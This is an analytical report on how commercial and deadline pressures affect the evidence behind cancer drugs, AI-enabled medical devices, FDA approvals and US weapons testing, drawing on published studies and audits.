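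Guedj and Scharfstein found that neither the originality of the drugs nor the size of their markets explained the gap, though either could have been a good reason for early-stage companies to accept worse odds. Allowing for tumor responses and side effects in phase 1 did not narrow the gap either, so early-stage companies went ahead more often on similar results. The few drugs they launched averaged $108 million in third-year sales, compared with $204 million for those of large companies, although large companies also have bigger sales forces. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira had earlier found a milder version of the pattern and attributed it to experience, since companies that have run many trials may run them better. Inexperience may well explain part of the gap, but it does not explain why the companies with more cash did worst.

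Reluctance to quit cannot be the whole explanation. If the early-stage companies with more cash had only added some weak drugs to a normal selection, about 16% of their 41 phase 1 drugs, or six or seven, would still have reached phase 3, but only one did. Their drugs may have been weaker from the start, perhaps because the companies raised money when investors were enthusiastic about biotechnology and not very choosy. Some companies may also have been unable to afford phase 3, which cost large companies $86 million on average. With numbers this small, chance could also account for some of the gap.

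Companies short of money went ahead about as readily as mature ones, whereas one would expect them to go ahead most readily if commercial pressure were the cause. This gives some support to Robert Gourdie's view that investors act as a check. Partners were less of a check, since the 62% or so of early-stage drugs that had an alliance moved to phase 2 about as often as the rest. These alliances were typically with a large pharmaceutical company that paid for trials in return for rights to the drug. The managers' career stake in a single project is a conflict of interest, and it seems to do most damage when nobody outside the company has to approve the next trial.

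These companies ran additional trials on drugs with poor prospects rather than skipping tests, and the patients who enrolled risked side effects for about half the chance of a response. Most of the weak drugs then failed before reaching the market. Among drugs that entered phase 2 within two years, the FDA had approved 8.5% of those from early-stage companies and 28.6% of those from mature companies. The harm from going ahead too readily therefore fell mainly on trial volunteers and shareholders, and much less on later patients.

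### Trials that use up the patent

A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file for one when they discover a compound, long before they can sell it. Each year of testing therefore leaves one less year of protected sales. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) asked whether this steers companies toward drugs they can test quickly.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* uses two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 to illustrate that longer trials leave less patent protection. The first, paid for by the private company Cougar Biotechnology, studied patients whose cancer had already spread. It took three years, with a median follow-up of 12.8 months. The second, paid for by the government's National Cancer Institute, studied patients whose cancer was still localized, most of whom could expect to live for many years. Showing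 that the treatment extended their lives took 18 years, with a median follow-up of 9.1 years. If a company had filed for a patent on the day each trial began, it would have had 17 years of protection left after the first trial and two after the second. US law gives back half the time spent in trials, up to five years, which would have raised the two years to seven.

Budish and colleagues counted the cancer trials registered from 1973 to 2011 for 201 groups of patients, defined by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. This alone proves little, because early cancers might be harder to treat or their patients less willing to try new drugs.

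For many blood cancer drugs, regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The surrogate is the disappearance of cancer from the blood and bone marrow, which doctors can see long before they know whether patients live longer. Trials can therefore be short even if patients survive for years. The shortage of trials for longer-lived patients seen elsewhere does not appear among blood cancers, so difficult science or weak demand is unlikely to explain it.

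A second check compares trials by funder. Any funder might prefer a quick answer, and the number of government-funded trials fell by 8.6% for each 10-point rise in survival. The number of privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4%. The registry named no sponsor for about half the trials, which weakens this comparison, although the gaps would bias it only if they varied with survival. The history of cancer prevention, where trials are longest, fits this pattern. All six preventive drugs and vaccines that the FDA had approved relied on a surrogate endpoint or on government-funded trials. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect comes from patent time lost during trials and how much from impatient managers and shareholders.

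This study found that companies chose different projects, not that they tested a given drug less. A company that follows patients for two years instead of one loses a year of protected sales, but the study did not measure that choice. *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models* (2025) reports that company trials are shorter than those of academic centers and government agencies, but this could be because companies pick questions with quicker answers.

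Surrogate endpoints ease the conflict between speed and evidence only if they predict the real outcome. For example, the level of a protein called PSA rises with the extent of prostate cancer but does not drive the disease, so a drug could lower PSA without helping anyone live longer. For blood cancers the surrogates seem to have worked, because survival improved more than in other cancers with similar initial prospects. Budish and colleagues estimate that trials as short as those for blood cancers would have given Americans diagnosed with other cancers in 2003 about 890,000 more years of life, worth $89 billion (with a range of $7 billion to $172 billion).

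A surrogate endpoint can show a benefit early, but it doesn't reveal a side effect that takes three years to appear. The choice of patients can also hide harm. In *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*, Abaluck, Agha and Shah (2025) predicted that cancer drugs would cause 15% more serious adverse events in their intended patients than in trial participants, or one more hospitalization a year for every 25 patients treated. They did not compare companies with different incentives, so their result cannot show whether commercial motives affect who gets into a trial.

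### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Drug companies must run trials in patients before they can sell a drug, but most makers of AI-enabled medical devices can sell theirs without testing them on patients. Most of these devices are programs that help doctors read scans, and nearly all reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), that earlier device may have lacked rigorous validation.

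*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, the kind of fault validation should catch.

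Lee and colleagues then found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices whose FDA summary reported no clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and 5.9 times higher for those made by publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Each estimate adjusts for the other factor, as well as for the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies lacked validation, compared with 78% of those from established publicly traded companies and 97% of those from smaller ones.

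Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing publicly traded companies to launch sooner, but say the idea needs further study. They did not measure investor pressure or how quickly companies launched. A publicly traded company may also sell more units, so more customers could notice a fault, and it may have more staff looking for faults. A recall happens only when somebody finds a problem and acts on it, which a careless company might not do. The validation data may also be incomplete, since a company may have tested a device without the FDA's public summary mentioning it.

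A later analysis makes the link between validation and recalls look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. Before adjustment, the result matches the earlier one: companies recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. But they also recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of standalone software. After accounting for this and many other features, Ren and colleagues estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% for a typical device without a study and 3.7% for one with a study. The uncertainty around both estimates is much wider than the difference between them.

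Ren and colleagues did not look at who owned the makers. If publicly traded companies make more of the devices with hardware, that could explain much of those devices' higher recall rate, but nobody has tested this. The adjusted figures may also understate the value of validation. The model adjusts for problems that users reported after launch, such as software used in ways its maker had not expected. Poor validation may lead to recalls through those problems, so adjusting for them could remove part of validation's effect. A better test of the investor explanation would compare similar devices from the same company before and after it went public.

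### Waiting for a rival's results

Hill and Stein found that scientists hurry when they fear a rival, but drug companies sometimes slow down. Since 2017, a US rule has required companies to post the results of most trials, even if the drug never wins approval. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025) report in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that the share of unsuccessful phase 2 trials with published results rose from 60% to 75%. Over the same period, the median length of a phase 2 trial rose from about 700 days to about 900, and companies took longer to follow a phase 1 trial with another.

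After the rule took effect, companies also became less likely to start a phase 2 trial while related trials had finished but not yet reported, a pattern that was absent before. They seem to have been waiting to learn from their rivals' results, though rising costs could also have slowed trials. Waiting can spare volunteers a drug similar to one that has just failed, but a slower trial is not necessarily more thorough. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight.

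Disclosure may also affect safety after launch. According to NEOMA Business School's summary of their work, Hsu, Lee, Moon and Oh (2025) found that drugs developed under mandatory trial reporting were safer for patients, but that companies developed fewer of them. They estimate that patients would have gained 7.6 million years of healthy life if the affected laboratories had kept up with their peers' research. Companies that drop doubtful projects may also drop some good ones.

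Without such a rule, companies facing competition tend to withhold evidence. Kao's *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (2022) found that companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish trial results, partly to keep rivals from learning from them. Mandatory reporting still leaves companies some discretion. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) reports that Rathee, Malik and Salandra found that, under competition, some companies hurry to report before their rivals, edit a trial's objectives after it has ended, or support the results with favorably worded papers.

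Changing a trial's objectives after seeing the data can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose a trial measures five independent outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success when the drug does nothing. A company that names one outcome in advance has a 5% chance of a false success. If it chooses after seeing the data, the chance that at least one outcome looks like a success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Treatment and follow-up are the same in both cases, so comparing test time and sample size would not reveal that the evidence is weaker.

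### The regulator's minimum and the cost of stopping

Commercial incentives seem to do the least harm before launch when a regulator requires proof in patients. The early-stage companies that kept developing weak cancer drugs still had to meet that requirement, and few of their drugs did. A device maker can often sell a product without validating it, so the company itself decides how much evidence to collect.

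Beyond the regulator's minimum, how much evidence a firm requires depends largely on who pays for the next step and what they would lose. Investors raise the standard when a company needs their money and they can see the trial results. Managers who already have the cash and would lose their company by stopping have reason to accept weaker evidence. Limited patent life adds to the pressure when benefits or harms take years to appear, which is also when investors and liability do the least to restrain firms.

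For drugs, the strength of the minimum evidence requirement also depends on how carefully the FDA examines what companies submit, and the agency has its own deadlines.

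## Do review deadlines let more unsafe drugs through?

Since the 1990s the FDA has reviewed new drugs under deadlines, and researchers disagree about whether this has harmed patients. Drugs that the agency approves in the last weeks before a deadline seem to have more safety problems later, but the size of the gap depends on a few drugs, and FDA officials who repeated the test found no gap. A short review does not look dangerous in itself. There is more reason to worry about drugs that reach the market with less evidence, which depends on how long companies test them rather than on the length of the FDA's review.

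### The review clock

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, critics complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about good drugs it rejected. Congress, the agency and the industry struck a bargain in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies would pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA would finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline was six months for a priority drug, meaning one that offers a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for a standard one. A 1997 law cut the standard deadline to ten months. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million a year that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

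Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* why officials would take such a deadline seriously. A late review is immediately visible and could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars for staff, while a bad approval may take years to come to light, if it ever does. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem again, because punctuality is much easier to measure than care. The incentive to finish a review weakens once the deadline has passed, because a late drug can no longer count toward the year's target.

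A review deadline limits only the time that reviewers spend on evidence the company has already collected. Another two months would give them more time to question the company, consult outside experts and write the label. A rushed review could therefore lead the FDA to approve a drug it should have refused, or to approve a reasonable drug with the wrong dose or without a warning that doctors needed.

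### Approvals just before the deadline

The crudest test compares drugs approved before and after the law. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law later received a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. But medicine and drug monitoring changed in many other ways over those decades, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of deadlines.

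Carpenter and colleagues used a better method, looking at when in the review each approval came. They took 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated, for each month of review, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the law. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the twelve-month deadline, and in the tenth after the 1997 law shortened the deadline to ten months. The peak moved with the deadline, which strongly suggests that the deadline caused it, although the drop after the peak was not statistically significant under the ten-month deadline.

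Some drugs that the FDA approved under the act and companies later withdrew show this bunching. According to the agency's list of dates, it approved the painkiller Bextra exactly ten months after receiving the application, and the cholesterol drug Baycol exactly twelve months after. Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, had a six-month deadline, and the agency approved it three days before that deadline.

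To find out whether such drugs did worse in general, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. This part of the study covered 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, how many drugs already existed for the disease, and how many drugs the company had already gotten approved. They reported the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event in the two groups. The odds are the number of drugs that had the event divided by the number that did not.

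Deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 and 1.5 to 32, respectively. The ranges are wide because withdrawals are rare, and both are compatible with a true ratio of 2. Deadline drugs also drew more safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues got broadly similar results when they matched each deadline drug with similar drugs approved at other times.

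Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last stage of the review, when officials settle the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA took fewer drugs to its outside advisory committees after the deadlines began. Drugs approved just before a deadline seemed the least likely to have had such a meeting, but the result was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

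### The dispute over the counts

The 2012 figures followed a public dispute. Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a first version of the analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008) reported the FDA's reply that its own database of approval times differed from theirs. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the FDA, said that the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready". The FDA then released its own counts, and its economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues sent their objections to the journal.

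Carpenter answered in the same journal that July. He conceded that the first version had omitted four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" itself. In the original study, 14% of the deadline drugs had a severe safety problem, meaning a boxed warning or a withdrawal, compared with 3% of the others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008) gives the corrected figures as 15% and 5%. When Carpenter extended the data through 2007, the figures rose to 20% and 9.7%, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* (2008).

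Both sides divided the drugs into 88 deadline approvals and 226 others, so their counts are comparable. The third row counts each drug once, because four drugs appear on both FDA lists.

| Safety problem by the end of 2007 | Deadline approvals (88) | Other approvals (226) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety withdrawal, FDA's count | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| New boxed warning, FDA's count | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |
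| Either, from the FDA's lists | 13 (14.8%) | 23 (10.2%) |
| Either, Carpenter's corrected count | about 18 (20%) | about 22 (9.7%) |

The FDA and Carpenter almost agree about the other approvals but differ over some five of the 88 drugs. Those five determine whether the gap could easily be due to chance. In a simple test of two proportions, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the FDA's lists about 25% of the time, and a gap as large as Carpenter's about 1% of the time.

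The FDA correctly argued that its counts showed no statistically significant difference. But with only eleven withdrawals in all, such a test could easily miss even a real doubling of the risk. For both outcomes, the difference was in the same direction as in Carpenter's figures, and the odds of withdrawal were still 2.2 times as high for the deadline drugs. The FDA's figures also don't adjust for differences between the two groups of drugs. On Carpenter's figures, about nine more of the 88 deadline drugs had severe problems than would have at the other group's rate. Those nine were spread over thirteen years of approvals, though each may have reached a great many patients.

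### Two later studies with different answers

Nardinelli returned to the question with other FDA officials in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). The paper used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs that companies had submitted since November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 of them had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received a new boxed warning. Neither how close the approval came to the goal date nor the number of patients in the trials predicted either outcome. The result for patient numbers is surprising, because larger trials might be expected to catch more harm.

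Two other features did predict new boxed warnings. Priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely to receive one, and drugs that already carried a boxed warning at approval were 3.88 times as likely to receive another. The officials concluded that reviewers could probably not have foreseen these problems from the data they had. Schick and colleagues pointed out that priority drugs treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept more risk (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials*), so the priority result need not mean that a six-month review is too short.

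In the same year, Downing and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. They followed the drugs for a median of 11.7 years after approval, according to the medical news site Healio (2017). There were 123 postmarket safety events (3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications), which affected 32% of the drugs. Events were 1.90 times as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05), according to the abstract reprinted in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*. They were 0.46 times as frequent among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days (0.24 to 0.87).

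The last two results are compatible, even though deadlines are supposed to do harm by shortening reviews. A priority drug approved just before its six-month deadline belongs to both groups, and in this kind of model the two effects multiply. Its expected rate of safety events is therefore 1.90 × 0.46, or about 0.87, times that of a drug with a longer review and no deadline near. A standard drug approved just before its ten-month deadline has an expected rate 1.90 times that baseline. On these figures, later safety events are more closely associated with approval just before a deadline than with the length of the review.

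### Why the results differ

The studies counted different things. Schick and colleagues recorded whether a drug ever received a boxed warning or was withdrawn. Downing and colleagues counted every event, so one drug with four safety communications counts as much as four drugs with one each, and nearly half of their events were safety communications. Only three of their events were withdrawals, too few to draw conclusions about the outcome for which Carpenter and colleagues had found the largest effect.

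The periods also differ. Schick and colleagues started in November 1997, so they left out the first five years of the user-fee program. On the FDA's list, three of the five deadline drugs that companies withdrew, including Baycol and the diabetes drug Rezulin, were submitted before then. So were three of the six withdrawn drugs in the other group. Leaving out the early years therefore makes the comparison less precise but doesn't obviously favor either group. With so few cases, a study can miss a real effect.

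Boxed warnings are also an imperfect sign of a rushed review. In 2004 and 2005 the FDA ordered them for all antidepressants and for the newer antipsychotics as a class. Those drugs account for seven of the 19 boxed warnings in the FDA's "other approvals" group, and a rushed review of one drug can't explain a warning given to every drug of its kind. In the deadline group, the diabetes drugs Avandia and Actos likewise received their warnings on the same day in 2007. The longer a study follows its drugs, the more of these class-wide warnings it will include, which tends to hide any difference that haste made, and Schick and colleagues followed their drugs until 2016.

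The comparison group is also a problem, because this "other" group mixes drugs that were easy to approve with drugs that needed two or three attempts. Reviewers with serious doubts near the deadline can send the application back to the company, which ends the cycle on time. If the company then satisfies them, the drug counts as an approval away from the deadline. The painkiller Duract still harmed patients after three review cycles over almost 28 months, and its maker withdrew it less than a year after approval.

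A long review may be a sign that a drug has safety problems. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, studied 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, of which 23.2% had a postmarket safety event. Among the 260 most recent drugs, those reviewed for more than 400 days reached their first event in about a sixth of the time the others took. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 3% to 73% of the time. Still, the natural explanation is that reviewers take longer over drugs that worry them and finish quickly when the data are clean. That would explain Downing's result on short reviews even if speed itself has no benefit.

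The same reasoning is the best objection to Carpenter. The drugs still under review in the last two months before a deadline may mostly be the difficult ones, which would have caused problems whenever they were approved. His adjustments for disease and novelty make this less likely but can't rule it out, because nobody recorded how worried the reviewers were. Both sides also had a stake in the result. Schick and colleagues were judging their own agency from an internal database, and Carpenter was defending a published claim, though he put his raw data online.

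### Deadlines that nobody set

A fairer test would use dates that have nothing to do with the drug, such as the end of the year or a national holiday. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve far more drugs in December than in any other month. In the United States, December accounts for about 15% of approvals, compared with the 8% expected from an even spread. In the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea together, it accounts for 21%. Approvals also rise at the end of each month. American regulators approve more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian regulators in the week before the Lunar New Year, but not the other way round. No law requires these increases, and Cohen and colleagues think they happen because officials like to finish pending work before a break.

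Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. In the United States, drugs approved just before Thanksgiving also had more reports. The December effect was larger in years when that month was especially crowded. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year, since December drugs were no more novel than others and had not spent longer under review. The extra reports were for drugs the FDA actually approved in December, while drugs whose application dates pointed to a December decision had no more reported harm than the rest. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to come from companies timing their applications to be judged in a busy month.

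This design deals with selection better than the user-fee studies do, but its measure of harm is worse. Anyone can report an adverse effect without showing that the drug caused it, and widely used drugs collect more reports. The pattern held after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the size of each drug's market in the United States. In the American data, the December result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance once the comparison is limited to the same disease and year. The European result meets that standard.

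Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The lower figure starts from the 77 drugs approved in an average December. They assume that each drug has 240 more adverse-event reports because its review was rushed, and that 7.6% of the reports concern deaths. This gives about 1,400 deaths, but only if the drugs caused all of them, which the reports cannot establish. The estimate also leaves out what patients gained from getting the drugs. Cohen and colleagues say that if regulators are generally too cautious, laxer reviews might do more good than harm, but a regulator correcting for too much caution would be unlikely to relax its reviews only in December.

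The studies make it fairly likely that decisions rushed through before a particular date are somewhat worse than others. The effect is probably smaller than the odds ratios reported in 2012 suggest, and it may come as much from careless labels as from drugs that should never have been approved. If so, the remedy is more time for the last steps of the review. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the FDA could look again in January at drugs approved in the December rush, before letting them go on sale.

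### Faster review and thinner evidence

Priority review and accelerated approval speed up different stages of bringing a drug to market. Priority review takes four months off the time the FDA spends reviewing an application. Accelerated approval, which also dates from 1992, shortens the trials. It lets a company win approval for a drug against a serious disease by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor shrinkage, and confirm the benefit to patients afterwards. Michaeli and colleagues cite estimates that measuring tumor response instead of survival shortens a cancer trial by 19 months. In another study they cite, cancer drugs with accelerated approval reached the market 3.9 years sooner than those with standard approval.

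The trials behind accelerated approvals also tend to be smaller, and by the rule of three a smaller trial can miss a more common harm. Reviewers then have less evidence, however long they take. If thin evidence is what harms patients, accelerated approvals should lead to more safety problems than quick reviews do. Consistent with this, Downing and colleagues found that accelerated approvals had 2.20 times the rate of postmarket safety events (1.15 to 4.21), while reviews under 200 days had less than half the rate of longer ones. The selection problem still applies to this comparison.

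A more recent study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), followed the 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, without a comparison group. By April 2025 the FDA had taken some safety action on 36 of them, or 69%, after a median of 2.2 years. This figure is not comparable with Downing's 32% because it mostly reflects additions to the ordinary warnings section of the label, which Downing did not count. Six of the drugs received a new boxed warning, four were the subject of a safety communication, and companies withdrew two for safety reasons. Some drugs may be in more than one of these groups, so at most 12 of the 52, or 23%, had an event of the kind Downing counted. Most of the cancer drugs had been on the market for less time than his, so the lower figure does not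 show that they were safer.

The study also shows that the number of safety actions depends heavily on how closely drugs are studied after approval. The FDA requires companies to run further trials after accelerated approval, and for 13 of the drugs these had to include a safety analysis. Twelve of the 13 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Likewise, 26 of the 33 drugs that went on to full approval had new warnings added, compared with 3 of the 11 whose cancer use was later withdrawn. Doctors and researchers had probably given the fully approved drugs to more patients for longer, and so learned more about them. Those drugs are unlikely to have been more dangerous. If a drug's maker never finishes the follow-up study, the drug can go without new warnings because its risks were not checked.

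Late follow-up is therefore the weak point of accelerated approval. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, which examined the drugs approved in 2020, warns that accepting less evidence at approval usually pushes the work into later studies, and that the FDA may not be able to make companies finish them on time. The many unfinished studies of drugs approved in 2008 support this concern. The FDA faces a penalty for missing its review deadlines, but for most of the history of accelerated approval, companies' deadlines for confirmatory trials have been weakly enforced.

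### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much faster review than any of these studies covers. It promises companies with a National Priority Voucher a decision within one to two months of their final application. The agency gives the vouchers to products that serve what it regards as national priorities, including unmet medical needs and drug manufacturing in the United States.

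The FDA defends the program by arguing that much of a normal review is spent waiting as an application passes from one office to the next. Under a voucher, the company submits its manufacturing data and a draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, and specialists from the offices meet to judge it together. The agency also kept the right to extend a review if the data are incomplete, the trial results ambiguous or the application unusually complex.

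The FDA has needed that right. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the agency had delayed reviews of drugs in the program after its own reviewers raised concerns. The delays show that reviewers could still hold up a drug that worried them, which a safety margin requires. But they also show that the promised time was too short for some of the first drugs chosen, and they are not evidence about drugs where a reviewer had milder doubts and let the date stand.

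Most of the reviews of under 200 days in Downing's study were close to the six-month priority deadline, so their good safety record is little evidence that a 45-day review would be safe. In 1993 the FDA approved Orlaam, a treatment for opioid addiction, 18 days after receiving the application. The drug left the market on safety grounds ten years later, but one case can't show how often such fast reviews let unsafe drugs through. It is also too early to count the harms of the vouchers, since no drug can have been on sale under the program for more than 18 months, and the drugs in Downing's study that had safety events took a median of 4.2 years to have their first.

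## What happens to weapons testing when the order is to field faster?

The US armed forces buy their own weapons, run most of the tests and decide when to field them. The main independent check on them is a small Pentagon office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut about three-quarters of its civilian positions, partly to get weapons to troops sooner. Auditors have documented the loss of oversight that followed. Nobody has yet shown that a faulty weapon reached troops as a result, though such a fault could take years to appear.

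### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

Congress created the office in 1983, after a 91–5 Senate vote. Lawmakers distrusted the services' tests of their own weapons, which had produced optimistic reports and missed serious flaws. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites two Army weapons that had exposed the problem: the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

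The Sergeant York gun was the new office's first major case. Jones (2025) writes in *After DOT&E* that the Army rushed it into production after too little developmental testing, which checks a design against its technical requirements. In later trials, it mistook a latrine's exhaust fans for enemy aircraft and fired at them. The office judged the gun ineffective, and the Pentagon canceled it in 1985 after spending about $1.8 billion.

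Congress made the office responsible for live-fire testing in 1986 because of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armored troop carrier. In live-fire tests, testers shoot at a combat-ready vehicle to learn what would happen to it and its crew. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley's performance. Colonel James Burton had pressed for realistic tests, which revealed fatal weaknesses that gentler tests had hidden.

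By law, a major weapons program cannot enter full-rate production until it has finished its operational tests and Congress has received the director's report on them. The director must also approve the test plan beforehand. The director cannot veto production, though CBS News calls the process a "signoff" in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. Officials told CNN that the office cannot legally shut a program down when it finds problems. Once Congress has the report, the Pentagon may mass-produce a weapon even if the director has called it ineffective.

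The office's power to stop a weapon therefore lies mostly in delay and embarrassment. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons buying under President Biden, explained that the office publishes an annual report, the press picks it up, and Congress pays attention. He doubted that the Air Force's own test center would have enough influence to get a fault fixed.

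### The cuts of May 2025

Hegseth gave his reasons in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated May 27. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to deploy weapons rapidly. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, gave officials seven days to end its contractor support, and promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

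Those savings would be about 80% of the office's budget, which CBS News put at $377 million. Most of them would have to come from contracts and other programs, because abolishing 96 civilian positions would save only $24 million a year if each cost $250,000.

Albon (2025) reports in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* that, according to anonymous sources, the office's plan to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile defense system had partly triggered the cuts. The Pentagon told CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome". Even without the sources' claim, the stated reasons for the cuts show pressure to field weapons faster.

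News outlets gave different figures for the office's size before the cuts, including 118 civilians and a total staff of 94. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 126 authorized civilian positions, filled or vacant, before the memo and 30 after it. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 were filled.

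GAO also broke down the positions by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land weapons | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Naval weapons | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air weapons | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic weapons | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column accounts for only 89 of the 126 positions, and the other 37 may have belonged to units that the office closed. By January 2026 the office had regained 15 positions. Cyber assessment had recovered almost fully, while land weapons had about a quarter of its former positions.

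The office also lost rank. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to two-star generals when they dealt with the services. The office replaced them with lower-ranking staff who also kept their existing jobs. Rank matters because the office has to persuade the services to fix the problems it finds.

### Fewer programs, and less time for each

The office keeps a list of the programs whose testing it oversees. The list held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that GAO found some of the removed programs had finished testing, merged or ended, while the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. The drop of 92 therefore doesn't show how many weapons lost a check they needed.

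Some of the removals are harder to explain by saying the work was finished. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office points out that the testing office dropped operational testing of the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which the Army is still developing to replace part of its Black Hawk helicopter fleet. POGO, a watchdog group, reports in its fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the same happened to the Army's new standard rifle, the XM7.

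The office's staff shrank proportionally more than its list of programs. Before the cuts, it had about two programs for each authorized civilian position. With 173 programs, it had nearly six per position when staffing fell to its low of 30 positions, and almost four after a partial recovery to 45. These ratios understate the change because they leave out the contractors. Action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had more programs, programs in fields they did not know well, or both. They also lost some of their secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

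Much of the office's technical work came from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit applied research institute that does research for the government. IDA handled validation, analyzing test results and managing the central store of raw test data. In June 2025 its president, Norton Schwartz, told staff that the Pentagon was "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office and that IDA could not keep its current staff without the money.

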